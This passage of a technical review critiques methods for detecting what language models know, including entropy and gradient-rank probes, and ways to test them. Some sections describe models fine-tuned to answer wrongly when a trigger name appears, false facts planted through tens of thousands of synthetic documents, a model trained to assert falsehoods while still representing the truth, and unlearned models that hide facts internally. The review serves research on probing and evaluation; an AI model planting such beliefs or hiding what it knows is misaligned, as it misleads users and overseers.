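$$E = -\sum_{w \in V} P(w)\log P(w), \qquad r_t = |E_{t-1} - E_t|$$

Low entropy means the model is confident. The reward $r_t$ is the change in entropy from one reply to the next, because Wang and Lu expect entropy to change sharply at the edge of a model's knowledge. But the agent could earn high rewards by alternating between very easy and very hard questions, without finding any questions near that edge.

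KBD classifies a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy is 40 or lower, and as beyond it if the entropy is 170 or higher. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell between these limits. Wang and Lu conclude that the zone of uncertain knowledge is narrow.

The published questions suggest that entropy may instead reflect how many ways an answer can begin. Those classed as within the model's knowledge include "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?", with an entropy of 27. Those classed as beyond it include "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", at 206, and "Are there limits to human creativity?", at 211. A model that knows a great deal about telemedicine could still begin its answer in many ways.

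Reply length probably matters too. Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token cannot exceed 17 bits, so values near 200 must be totals over many tokens. Longer replies will tend to have higher totals, so the two groups may consist largely of questions with short answers and questions with long ones.

Low entropy does not guarantee a correct answer, either. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so the question about the treaty has no single right answer. The model was still confident enough for KBD to count it as known.

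To check their method, Wang and Lu first tested entropy as a measure of confidence on three sets of human-written questions, some answerable and some unanswerable. Entropy's average score across the two kinds of question was 67% to 70%, compared with 62% to 63% for the best alternative on each set. This supports using entropy to detect questions that have no known answer, but a model can also lack the answer to a question that other models or people could easily answer.

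They then compared KBD's questions with KUQ, one of the human-written sets. Each of three models recognized unanswerable questions about equally well in both sets. LLaMA 7B-Chat, for example, had an F1 score of 0.73 on each. The generated questions may therefore be an easily produced substitute for KUQ, but similar scores do not show that the questions lie at the edge of any particular model's knowledge.

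In the last comparison, KBD and human experts each questioned a model for up to 50 rounds. Both found questions with an entropy below 40, although the experts did so faster. Questions picked at random from a popular science book did not fall below 40. The agent had clearly learned to find questions that the model answers confidently, but it was trained to lower entropy, which was also the measure used to judge its success.

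None of these checks tests whether a question stays in the same category when it is reworded. Adding "Answer in one word" to the telemedicine question would probably lower the total entropy considerably, and might move the question across the supposed boundary.

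## Measuring a gap from gradients inside the model

PGDC uses gradients to find small changes to a prompt that make an answer more likely. *GRADE* (gradient dynamics for knowledge gap detection; Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and calculates how the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have to change instead. It uses the shape of that change to judge whether the model can answer the question, without changing the weights.

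### From a gradient to a score

A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. Developers train models by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. GRADE calculates the gradient for a single question but doesn't adjust the weights.

The loss can't depend on the right answer, because a probe has to work when the answer is unknown. GRADE-pre, the version that runs before the model answers, uses the entropy of the next-token distribution as its loss. This entropy is low when the model is confident.

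GRADE-post lets the model write an answer $y$ to the question $q$ and uses the improbability of that answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

For long solutions, it splits the text into steps at punctuation marks, treats each step separately and averages the results.

If a model dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1479, the GRADE-post gradient shows how to make "1479" more likely, not how far the model is from writing the correct year, "1494". GRADE therefore has to learn from labelled examples which gradients tend to accompany wrong answers.

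Wang and colleagues take the gradient of one weight matrix in each layer. It belongs to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a part of the layer that researchers widely regard as the main store of facts. For each token, the MLP computes a long intermediate vector and multiplies it by this matrix to produce its output. Let the rows of $h$ be the intermediate vectors for all tokens, and let the rows of $\Delta$ be error signals, which describe how the loss would respond to small changes in the MLP's output at each token. The gradient is then

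$$g = \Delta^{\top} h$$

Each row of $g$ is a weighted sum of the intermediate vectors, so the gradient lies within the space those vectors span. Wang and colleagues want to measure how much of this activated space the gradient fills. They rewrite the gradient in coordinates $A$ based on the intermediate vectors, and form one matrix for the gradient and one for the vectors:

$$A = g h^{\top}(h h^{\top})^{\dagger}, \qquad C_g = A^{\top}A, \qquad C_h = h h^{\top}$$

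The symbol $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

The next step is to count dimensions. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every independent direction, however faint, so in practice it depends on a cut-off. In one example, lowering the cut-off from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ raised the rank from 269 to 299. Stable rank avoids the cut-off by weighting each direction by its strength. If the strengths are $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_n$, the two versions of GRADE use

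$$r_{\text{pre}} = \sum_{i} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad r_{\text{post}} = \sum_{i} \frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_1^2}$$

For strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the ordinary rank is 4, $r_{\text{pre}}$ is 2 and $r_{\text{post}}$ is about 1.4. Squaring reduces the influence of the weaker directions.

GRADE divides the stable rank of $C_g$ by that of $C_h$ to get a rank ratio. For example, if the first is 2 and the second is 4, the ratio is 0.5. GRADE calculates this ratio in every layer and passes the ratios to a small neural network, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The probe accepts the question if the score is above 0.5.

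### What the ratio measures

Wang and colleagues interpret the ratio as the share of activated knowledge that would need updating, but the mathematics supports only a looser reading. The ratio reflects how many directions the update would take, not how large it would have to be, because stable rank ignores scale. Multiplying the whole gradient by 1,000, for example, leaves the ratio unchanged.

The projection also removes nothing from the gradient, because the gradient already lies in the space onto which GRADE projects it. If no intermediate vector is a linear combination of the others, which is normal for texts with far fewer tokens than the vectors have dimensions, the equations above simplify to $A = \Delta^{\top}$. The numerator then measures only how varied the error signals are across tokens, and the intermediate vectors affect the ratio only through the denominator. The ratio isn't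 strictly a share, because it can exceed 1 if the error signals are more varied than the intermediate vectors.

In the last layer, GRADE-pre's numerator is always 1. The loss depends only on the next token, and at that depth only the final token of the prompt can still affect the loss, so there is a single error signal. The last-layer ratio therefore depends only on the intermediate vectors.

The published results also do not support a simple rule that a higher ratio means a larger gap. In any one layer, the ratios for questions the model could and could not answer were hardly distinguishable. Thresholding the average, middle-layer or last-layer ratio worked clearly worse than giving the neural network the ratios from all layers. The useful information is in how the ratio changes from layer to layer, which the network has to learn from labels.

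### Why not use the hidden states directly?

The motive for GRADE is that hidden states also encode information unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. Wang and colleagues plotted last-layer hidden states in two dimensions for questions asked with and without a retrieved document. The points separated clearly by whether there was a document, but not by whether the answer was right. This shows that documents have a large effect on hidden states. It doesn't show that information about correctness is missing, because a classifier could find a distinction in thousands of dimensions that a two-dimensional plot misses.

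They also examined the effect of input length, using HotpotQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B could not answer even with retrieved documents. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The correlation with input length was 0.59 for the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 for the stable rank of the gradient and 0.18 for the rank ratio. Length therefore accounts for about 35% of the variance in hidden-state rank and 3% of the variance in the rank ratio.

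This is good evidence that dividing by the hidden-state rank removes most of the effect of length, but weaker evidence against hidden-state classifiers, which often use the vector at a single token. A single vector has rank 1 however long the text is, although its contents may still reflect the length.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple statistics of answer length could match or beat elaborate methods of detecting wrong answers, including semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues do not include a length-only baseline, so it is unclear how much of GRADE-post's success length alone could reproduce. But methods based on internal states do not necessarily depend on length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), one such detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 within each of four groups of outputs of similar length.

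### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on six datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA mostly test single facts, GSM8K and MATH contain math problems, and the other two are HotpotQA and MMLU. To label each question, they sampled ten answers, or five if it required written reasoning. On most datasets, the accuracy thresholds were 0.8 for answerable questions and 0.2 for unanswerable ones.

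The paper's main text describes labelling every question below the upper threshold as unanswerable, but the separate lower threshold suggests that the researchers left out questions between the two thresholds. If so, the test contains mostly clear cases, and scores would probably be lower on an unfiltered set.

Two of the baselines need no training. The first adds up the entropy of the tokens in the model's answer. The second, Internal Confidence, comes from *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025). It prompts the model to say whether it can answer the question, then calculates the probability of "Yes" from the hidden states at many layers and token positions. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities, centred on the last layer and token. Averaging does not always help. For the smallest model Chen and colleagues tested, the AUROC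 on TriviaQA was 0.647 with averaging and 0.649 using only the probability from the last layer and token.

The main trained baseline is Align-P, a hidden-state classifier from Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception*. It takes the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Ni and colleagues trained it on 1,000 questions the model had answered correctly and 1,000 it had not. (They used "Align-P" as the name of a score, and Wang and colleagues use it for the method.)

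The table gives accuracy followed by AUROC for one of the three models.

| Dataset | Align-P | GRADE-pre | GRADE-post |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.734 / 0.730 | 0.814 / 0.907 | 0.759 / 0.823 |
| TriviaQA | 0.725 / 0.799 | 0.832 / 0.932 | 0.781 / 0.818 |
| HotpotQA | 0.764 / 0.855 | 0.815 / 0.868 | 0.805 / 0.882 |
| MMLU | 0.782 / 0.534 | 0.750 / 0.809 | 0.768 / 0.838 |
| GSM8K | 0.727 / 0.776 | 0.745 / 0.783 | 0.776 / 0.821 |
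| MATH | 0.613 / 0.636 | 0.794 / 0.813 | 0.871 / 0.934 |

Of the 36 such comparisons across all three models, GRADE-post had the best result in 19, GRADE-pre in 14 and Align-P in 3. The paper's text, however, attributes the 19 to GRADE-pre. GRADE-pre did best on single facts, while GRADE-post did best on mathematics, where the written solution contains information that the question does not.

Align-P's three wins were all for accuracy on MMLU, where it had the highest accuracy in the table but an AUROC close to guessing. A probe produces this pattern when it gives nearly every question the more common verdict. So this loss is weak evidence against GRADE, but it also means that GRADE's accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77 may be no better than a constant verdict would achieve.

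Align-P is a weak baseline for accuracy. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 27.5% of NQ questions correctly, so rejecting every question would have given the right verdict 72.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% for Align-P. On HotpotQA, Align-P beat rejecting every question by only 0.2 percentage points. The AUROC comparisons are therefore better evidence for GRADE.

Wang and colleagues later added three more baselines for Llama, and GRADE-pre beat them in 10 of 12 comparisons. CoE, which tracks how hidden states change across layers, had higher accuracy on MMLU (0.724 against 0.703). Checking whether repeated answers agreed had a slightly higher AUROC on HotpotQA (0.825 against 0.810).

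On 500 questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, GRADE rejected 72.6% of the answers, Align-P 67.5% and the entropy baseline 32.8%. Checking for agreement rejected none, because the questions were chosen for their consistent answers. Because every answer in this set was wrong, a probe that rejects everything would have scored 100%. The test also needs a matching set of questions that the model repeatedly answers correctly.

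When Wang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, GRADE-post transferred best. GRADE-pre and Align-P lost considerable accuracy between NQ and TriviaQA, even though both datasets test mostly single facts. Because these results are accuracies, they do not show whether the ranking of questions got worse or only the threshold was wrong for the new dataset.

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026), from a second research group, used the same MLP matrices but compared the gradient's direction, not its rank, with average gradients for right and wrong answers. The loss measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with a fixed word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately". The AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86 on eleven models and four question sets. This makes it less likely that the success of gradient-based probes depends on one group's data, but it does not support the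 rank ratio in particular.

### Does the verdict survive a paraphrase?

To test robustness, Wang and colleagues instructed a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to paraphrase every question while preserving the meaning and all names. They kept only pairs in which the model's success at answering stayed the same, and compared each probe's performance before and after paraphrasing. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, then in AUROC, both in percent.

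| Dataset | Internal Confidence | Align-P | GRADE-pre | GRADE-post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 21.7 / 4.0 | 7.5 / 3.6 | 6.5 / 3.0 | 9.6 / 3.7 |
| TriviaQA | 3.9 / 2.1 | 15.8 / 17.3 | 6.1 / 10.1 | 5.2 / 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | 3.8 / 0.4 | 4.2 / 5.9 | 3.1 / 8.3 | 3.2 / 3.3 |
| MMLU | 3.3 / 2.0 | 11.9 / 27.6 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 16.2 / 1.8 | 0.7 / 2.3 | 0.6 / 1.8 | 0.5 / 1.2 |
| MATH | 21.7 / 20.5 | 9.3 / 42.0 | 8.1 / 6.3 | 7.4 / 3.5 |

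One of the GRADE versions had the smallest change in accuracy on every dataset except TriviaQA. Internal Confidence had the most stable AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and GRADE-pre's AUROC changed more than Align-P's on HotpotQA. On NQ and GSM8K, Internal Confidence's accuracy changed a great deal while its AUROC hardly moved. This suggests that its scores shifted together, which a new threshold could largely correct.

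Align-P's largest changes are difficult to interpret. Wang and colleagues describe the 27.6% change on MMLU as a drop, but an AUROC must start at 0.69 or higher to fall that far and stay above 0.5. Align-P's AUROC started at 0.534 in the earlier table. A 27.6% drop from there would mean that the classifier ranked questions worse than chance, which would be a strange effect for a paraphrase.

A more basic problem is that accuracy, like Abstain F1, can stay the same while many verdicts change. Suppose a probe gives the right verdict on 800 of 1,000 questions whose labels stay the same when paraphrased. After paraphrasing, 100 right verdicts become wrong and 100 wrong ones become right. Accuracy is still 80%, so the relative change is zero, but a fifth of the verdicts have changed. If the probe accepted half the questions each time, kappa would be 0.6, about the same as the best of Zhao and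 colleagues' probes for Mistral on MMLU with shuffled options.

The changes cancel in this example only if wrong verdicts flip four times as often as right ones. This is plausible if wrong verdicts tend to lie closer to the threshold. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found a similar imbalance when language models were compressed. Wrong answers were 1.4 to 4.9 times as likely to change as right ones, because the model's top two options usually had closer scores when it was wrong. Most compression methods changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points, yet up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

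The published figures therefore put only loose limits on how often GRADE changes its verdict. For a probe with an accuracy of 70%, a relative change of 0.4% could mean that the verdict changed on as few as 0.3% of questions or as many as about 60%. GRADE's true rate is probably far below the upper limit, but the accuracy results are not enough to determine how far.

Wang and colleagues could settle this with the verdicts they already have, by comparing each question's verdicts before and after paraphrasing and reporting the flip rate in each direction along with kappa. The same counts for Align-P and Internal Confidence would show whether GRADE is more stable. Rerunning the original questions would show how often verdicts change without any rewording. This baseline is especially important for GRADE-post, because its verdict depends on the answer the model happens to write. *Sirius-Tiamat*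 (2026), a study of small decision models, describes a similar control that subtracts the changes caused by restarting the software or regrouping the inputs.

Selecting pairs this way also makes the test easier. Leaving out questions whose correctness changed is fair to the probes, but it removes the facts most sensitive to wording, where a probe is most likely to be unstable. A complete test would report the excluded pairs separately.

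Ni and colleagues use this kind of instability as evidence of a gap. Their method, C³, rewrites a question as several multiple-choice versions using the model's own candidate answers, and lowers the confidence estimate if that confidence does not persist in the new format. This improved detection of questions the model could not answer by 5.6% on NQ and 4.9% on HotpotQA. GRADE is instead designed to produce a signal that stays the same, even though its motivation overlaps with Haller and colleagues' finding that signals of truth inside a model depend on surface form.

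### What GRADE costs

Like PGDC, GRADE works only on models whose weights are available. It also requires a backward pass through the layers to calculate the gradient. Wang and colleagues report that on GSM8K this added 0.05 to 0.12 seconds per reasoning step and increased memory use by 13% to 21%.

The reported extra time is at most 2.6%, but the baseline probably includes the time to write an answer. For Llama, the extra 0.063 seconds is 2.2% of about 2.9 seconds, far longer than an 8-billion-parameter model normally needs to read a short question. GRADE-pre is useful mainly because it can reject a question before the model writes anything, so a fairer comparison is with the time to read the question alone, and the extra time would be a much larger percentage of that. GRADE-post needs a backward pass for every step of a long solution.

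Producing the labels also requires a set of questions with known answers, each of which the model has to answer five or ten times. GRADE-pre transfers weakly between NQ and TriviaQA, which suggests that a new subject may require new labels, although refitting only the threshold would take fewer than retraining the network.

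## Testing probes on models whose knowledge is partly known

GRADE learns from correctness labels, and researchers score most other probes against them. But a model can guess the right answer by luck or miss a question it usually gets right. Researchers often accept this as a practical compromise. For example, when Gekhman and colleagues chose training questions for their classifier, they assumed that the model probably knew the answer if its greedy answer was correct.

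### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses at random on the other 40. It will get about 10 of those right, so it will score about 70%, and about one in seven of its correct answers will be a lucky guess.

These lucky answers lower the scores of even a perfect probe. If the probe accepts exactly the 60 questions whose answers the model knows, it rejects 10 that the model guessed correctly, and these rejections count as mistakes. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, its Abstain F1 is 0.86 and its AUROC is 0.93. A probe that also accepted those 10 would score higher, although it would be worse at detecting knowledge.

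*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests deducting points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Deducting a third of a point for each of the 30 wrong answers takes off 10 points, which brings the score back to 60. This corrects the total if the guesses are random, but doesn't identify which right answers were lucky.

Asking each question several times with the options reordered can identify most lucky guesses. If the model guesses independently among four options each time, it has a 1 in 64 chance of being right all three times it is asked. Of the 40 questions it doesn't know, about 0.6 would pass on average, so luck would account for about 1% of passing answers, compared with 14% when each question is asked once.

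A preference for certain positions can break this independence. Suppose the model picks option A whenever it doesn't know the answer. If researchers place the correct option at random each time, A will still be correct under all three shuffles only 1 time in 64. But if they shuffle only the wrong options, the model is right on each question either every time or never, and a quarter of its guesses pass. If they move the correct option to a different letter each time, none pass.

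Shuffling the options does not help when the model's guesses depend on their content. A model that picks the most familiar date will pick the same one in every order, so if a quarter of these guesses are right, luck still accounts for one in seven of its right answers. Guesses can also be better than random. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) cites an earlier finding that language models generally beat chance when they see only the options and not the question. If the model in the example could rule out two options each time, it would guess 20 of the 40 correctly and score 80%. These answers would not be pure luck, because ruling out options takes some knowledge.

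Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, used a much stricter test. They made 26 versions of each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by shuffling the options, removing some or adding "none of the above". GPT-4o answered 85% of the original questions correctly, but 73% correctly in every version. On MMLU, with up to 20 versions of each question, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 58% to 15%. The researchers treat the lower figures as a proxy for real knowledge, but a test this strict also penalizes occasional slips.

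Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, tried to separate ability from guessing habits statistically. They used the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions to estimate each model's ability, its preference for certain positions and the pattern it falls back on when a question is too hard. Leaving out either the position preferences or the fallback patterns hardly affected how well the method predicted answers it had not seen (about 70.6% instead of 70.7%). Each may partly compensate for the other. The method describes a model's general habits but does not determine whether it guessed on a particular question.

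### Models trained to give wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model to give wrong answers under known conditions, then test whether a probe still detects the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of two-option questions, producing 96 models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

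They then trained hidden-state classifiers on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A classifier that has learned to predict what the model will answer should follow Bob's errors, while one that has learned to detect the correct answer should not. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that a classifier recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

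The floor comes from a classifier trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from one trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts.

The best method compared the hidden states for the two possible answers to each question and recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on easy questions with Alice's name and tested it on hard questions with Bob's. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. This is good evidence that information about the right answer can survive inside a model trained to give a wrong one. A probe based on token probability could easily classify Bob's errors as correct, because training made those errors likely.

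The choice of layer mattered, however, because in later layers some classifiers followed the model's output instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that this can happen when the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give always match in the training data. A classifier then cannot learn to tell them apart, and testing it on similar data will not reveal the problem. Bob's prompts reveal it because the two answers differ in them.

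Mallen and colleagues also tested varied wording on Mistral 7B. When they replaced the single prompt template with a mixture of at least ten, the average share of the gap recovered fell from 63% to 41%. Nearly all of the decline came from methods that look for a truth signal without labels. The average for the five methods trained with labels fell only from 76% to 74%. But each question appeared in only one template, so the experiment does not show whether a classifier's output stays the same when a question is reworded.

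The researchers know how they trained the models to behave, but not which answers the models knew beforehand. On a two-option question, a model that doesn't know the answer will still get Alice's prompt right half the time by guessing. A probe may also find the right answer more easily when the model makes Bob's errors than when it makes natural ones, because a single name triggers Bob's errors and the model learned the correct rule alongside the faulty one. When Gemma names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, there is no such trigger to switch it between wrong and right answers.

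### Facts planted in an existing model

Planting a new fact lets researchers compare a model before and after it encounters that fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if it were true, and fine-tuned the model on these together with ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in the prompt and with editing the model's weights directly.

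The fine-tuned models used most of the planted facts in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it when challenged in the same way.

A standard hidden-state classifier, however, largely failed to detect this difference. After training on general true and false statements, it usually classified the planted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, both with fine-tuning and with prompting, except when the claim was wildly implausible. It therefore could not distinguish a claim stored by fine-tuning from one just supplied in the prompt, which is a serious failure for a knowledge probe.

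In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers planted 20 true and 20 false facts and trained classifiers specifically to tell true from false. They tested each classifier on a fact left out of its training. The classifiers detected most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

A probe may detect a planted falsehood even when the model believes it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the classifier used traces of this. Planted facts can also become unusually prominent, and some models mention them when answering only distantly related questions. Adding web pages and marking the generated documents with a special prefix reduced this effect, but a probe that works on planted facts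 may still be responding partly to their prominence.

Planting a claim in a model also does not always settle whether the model believes it, so a probe may have no clear answer to match. After the model was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it used this law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Whether the model believed the claim depends on which task is treated as the test of belief.

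Fine-tuning can also change a model's hidden states so much that an existing probe no longer works. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an internal measure of falsity averaged 0.534 for false facts in the original model but 0.013 in a fine-tuned one, about the same as for true facts. Either the model had stopped treating the claims as false or the measure had stopped working. The researchers refitted the measure to each fine-tuned model and still found almost no difference between true and false facts. The models' behaviour was consistent with this. When a user pushed back, the original model maintained the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% to 55% for the fine-tuned models.

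*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B to assert false facts, then used a probe to measure how far the true version of each fact still outranked the false one. The model asserted the falsehood each time, but the margin varied from fact to fact. Larger margins went with more misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the probe measures something real. But the probe is also the only direct evidence that the model still represents the truth, so the experiment cannot establish that the probe is accurate.

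### Biographies of invented people

Researchers who train a model from scratch control all of its training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They drew most of these facts at random, which makes correct guesses much less of a problem. With 67,200 possible birth dates, for example, a model will almost never guess the right one. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the dataset partly because no fact in its version can be inferred from another.

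Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, a model could predict the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. It had memorized the text almost perfectly, but it answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly. Varying the text made an enormous difference:

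| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers on the model's hidden states at several points in each biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, a classifier predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. When the model had seen five varied biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% as soon as the name had appeared.

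A classifier that uses the hidden state at the name would therefore reject a fact that the same kind of classifier accepts at the end of the biography. Each result accurately describes what the model can retrieve at that point in the text. By Yin and colleagues' lenient standard, the model knows the fact because at least one text elicits it, but someone who asks an ordinary question will not get the answer.

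A full record of what the model read about a person is not enough to predict whether it can answer questions about them. When the researchers added questions about half of the people to the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, still with only one biography per person. Varying some people's biographies also improved answers about people whose biographies did not vary.

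The experiment provides a useful test of knowledge probes. The model has memorized facts from both single and varied biographies, but a probe meant to detect facts the model can use should detect only those from varied biographies. The main limitation is that these models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained on little besides biographies. Well-known facts usually appear in many different texts in a large model's training data, so memorized but unusable facts are probably most common among obscure ones.

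### Facts removed from a model

Researchers can also try to remove facts that a model has learned, so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This is called unlearning. Kaleem (2026) used it in *Compared to What?* to test several internal measures. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of 108 invented people, then trained them to stop giving 48 of the answers.

Some of these models had their lower layers frozen during unlearning. The hidden states in those layers stayed the same as in the model that could still answer, so they kept any information they had about the birth cities. For comparison, Kaleem trained other models without the 48 facts. A good measure should distinguish a model that retains the facts but doesn't give them in its answers from one that never learned them.

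The table gives each measure's AUROC for telling models that hide the facts from models that never learned them.

| Measure | GPT-2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original wordings | 0.55 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Correct answers, paraphrases | 0.56–0.58 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Hidden-state classifier, last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.83–0.88 |
| Answer probability read from middle layers | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 |

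The models' answers revealed almost nothing, even when Kaleem paraphrased the questions. Both internal measures detected the hidden facts, as did a relearning test (AUROC 0.65 to 0.80), in which Kaleem fine-tuned a model on half of the removed facts and measured how much its accuracy improved on the other half. A probe can therefore give the same negative result under every wording and still miss information inside the model. However, Kaleem used the paraphrases only to test the models' answers, so it is unclear whether the classifiers' results would also survive rewording.

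Kaleem then applied the measures to models that had gone through unlearning without frozen layers. On Qwen3, after unlearning with a method called RMU, the classifier's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.54, which suggests that the facts were gone, but the relearning test gave 0.82, as if they were still there. The relearning score may be high because the weights stayed close to their earlier values, which would make relearning fast even if the model could no longer retrieve the facts.

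Kaleem reports the same conflict for another method, NPO, but the evidence is weaker. On Qwen3, the relearning test gave AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.61 and the last-layer classifier gave 0.57 to 0.62, which are nearly the same. The two results differ clearly only when Kaleem rescales them by the gap between a model that knows the facts and one that never learned them, and the rescaled relearning figures can be unstable.

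Unexpectedly, every unlearned model gave the removed answers a much lower probability than models that had never learned them. In Qwen3, the logarithm of this probability averaged −11.4 for a model that had never learned the facts and about −70 for the models that hid them. Part of the drop was due to general damage, because it also occurred for answers about people whom none of the models had learned about. The rest suggests that an extremely low probability can be a sign that training has suppressed an answer rather than that the model never encountered it.

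A model that has never seen a fact may also be able to guess it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested this with TOFU, a common set of invented facts for unlearning research. A model trained without some of these facts still predicted the answers fairly well, with a loss of about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 for unrelated new questions. The style of the answers apparently revealed much of their content. Labelling every untaught fact as unknown would therefore introduce errors.

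Unlearning can also affect only the wording used in training. To check for this, *GONE* (2026) used only direct questions during unlearning and saved paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multi-step questions for testing. Researchers could test knowledge probes the same way, by removing a fact using one set of wordings and checking whether a probe's verdict changes under the others.

### What an open training corpus can show

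The training text is the closest thing to a record of the facts a model learned in ordinary training. Most developers keep their training data private, but the data for the OLMo models, called Dolma, is public and searchable. Haller and colleagues used a tool called Infini-gram to count how often word sequences from their test statements appear in Dolma. Their main findings held when they used these counts instead of perplexity.

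Even if a search finds a sentence in the training data that dates the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494, the model may not have learned the date. Allen-Zhu and Li's models memorized sentences they could not use to answer questions. A model may also know the date when the search finds nothing, since, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, the training data may give it in different words, in French or in ungrammatical English. The model may even be able to work out a fact that no document states.

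Researchers can control or search a model's training text and can train the model to give certain answers, but they still have to infer what it knows from its answers or hidden states. Probes use the same evidence, so the standard for judging a probe is never fully independent of the probe.

The results may also not carry over from planted facts to ordinary ones. Slocum and colleagues planted each fact with 40,000 documents that all supported it, but in a model's training data an obscure fact may appear on only a few pages, some of which contradict each other. A threshold fitted to planted facts could be badly wrong for obscure ones.

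Planted facts are more useful for ruling out probes than for validating them. If a probe classifies an invented person's birth date as known before the model has seen that person's biography, the probe is almost certainly wrong under any reasonable definition of knowledge. If it does so only after the model has learned to give the date, it has passed a basic test but may still fail on facts the model picked up in ordinary training.

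## What can be checked without knowing what the model knows

Researchers can check whether a probe is consistent without knowing what the model knows. If a probe classifies a question as known and a paraphrase of it as unknown, and the model's knowledge has stayed the same, one of the two classifications must be wrong. A probe that changes its classification for a share $f$ of questions therefore has an average error rate of at least $f/2$ over the two wordings. For example, if the classification changes for 30% of questions, at least 15% of all classifications are wrong.

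A probe whose verdicts never change under rewording could still have any error rate from 0% to 100%, because it could be right about both wordings of a statement or wrong about both. Researchers can measure this stability without any labels, but stability alone does not establish validity, meaning that the verdicts match what the model knows.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers face a similar difficulty, which they call the oracle problem, when nobody knows a program's correct output. Metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the computer scientist T. Y. Chen, compares several outputs with one another instead of with a right answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write the general rule for a program $f$ as

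$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

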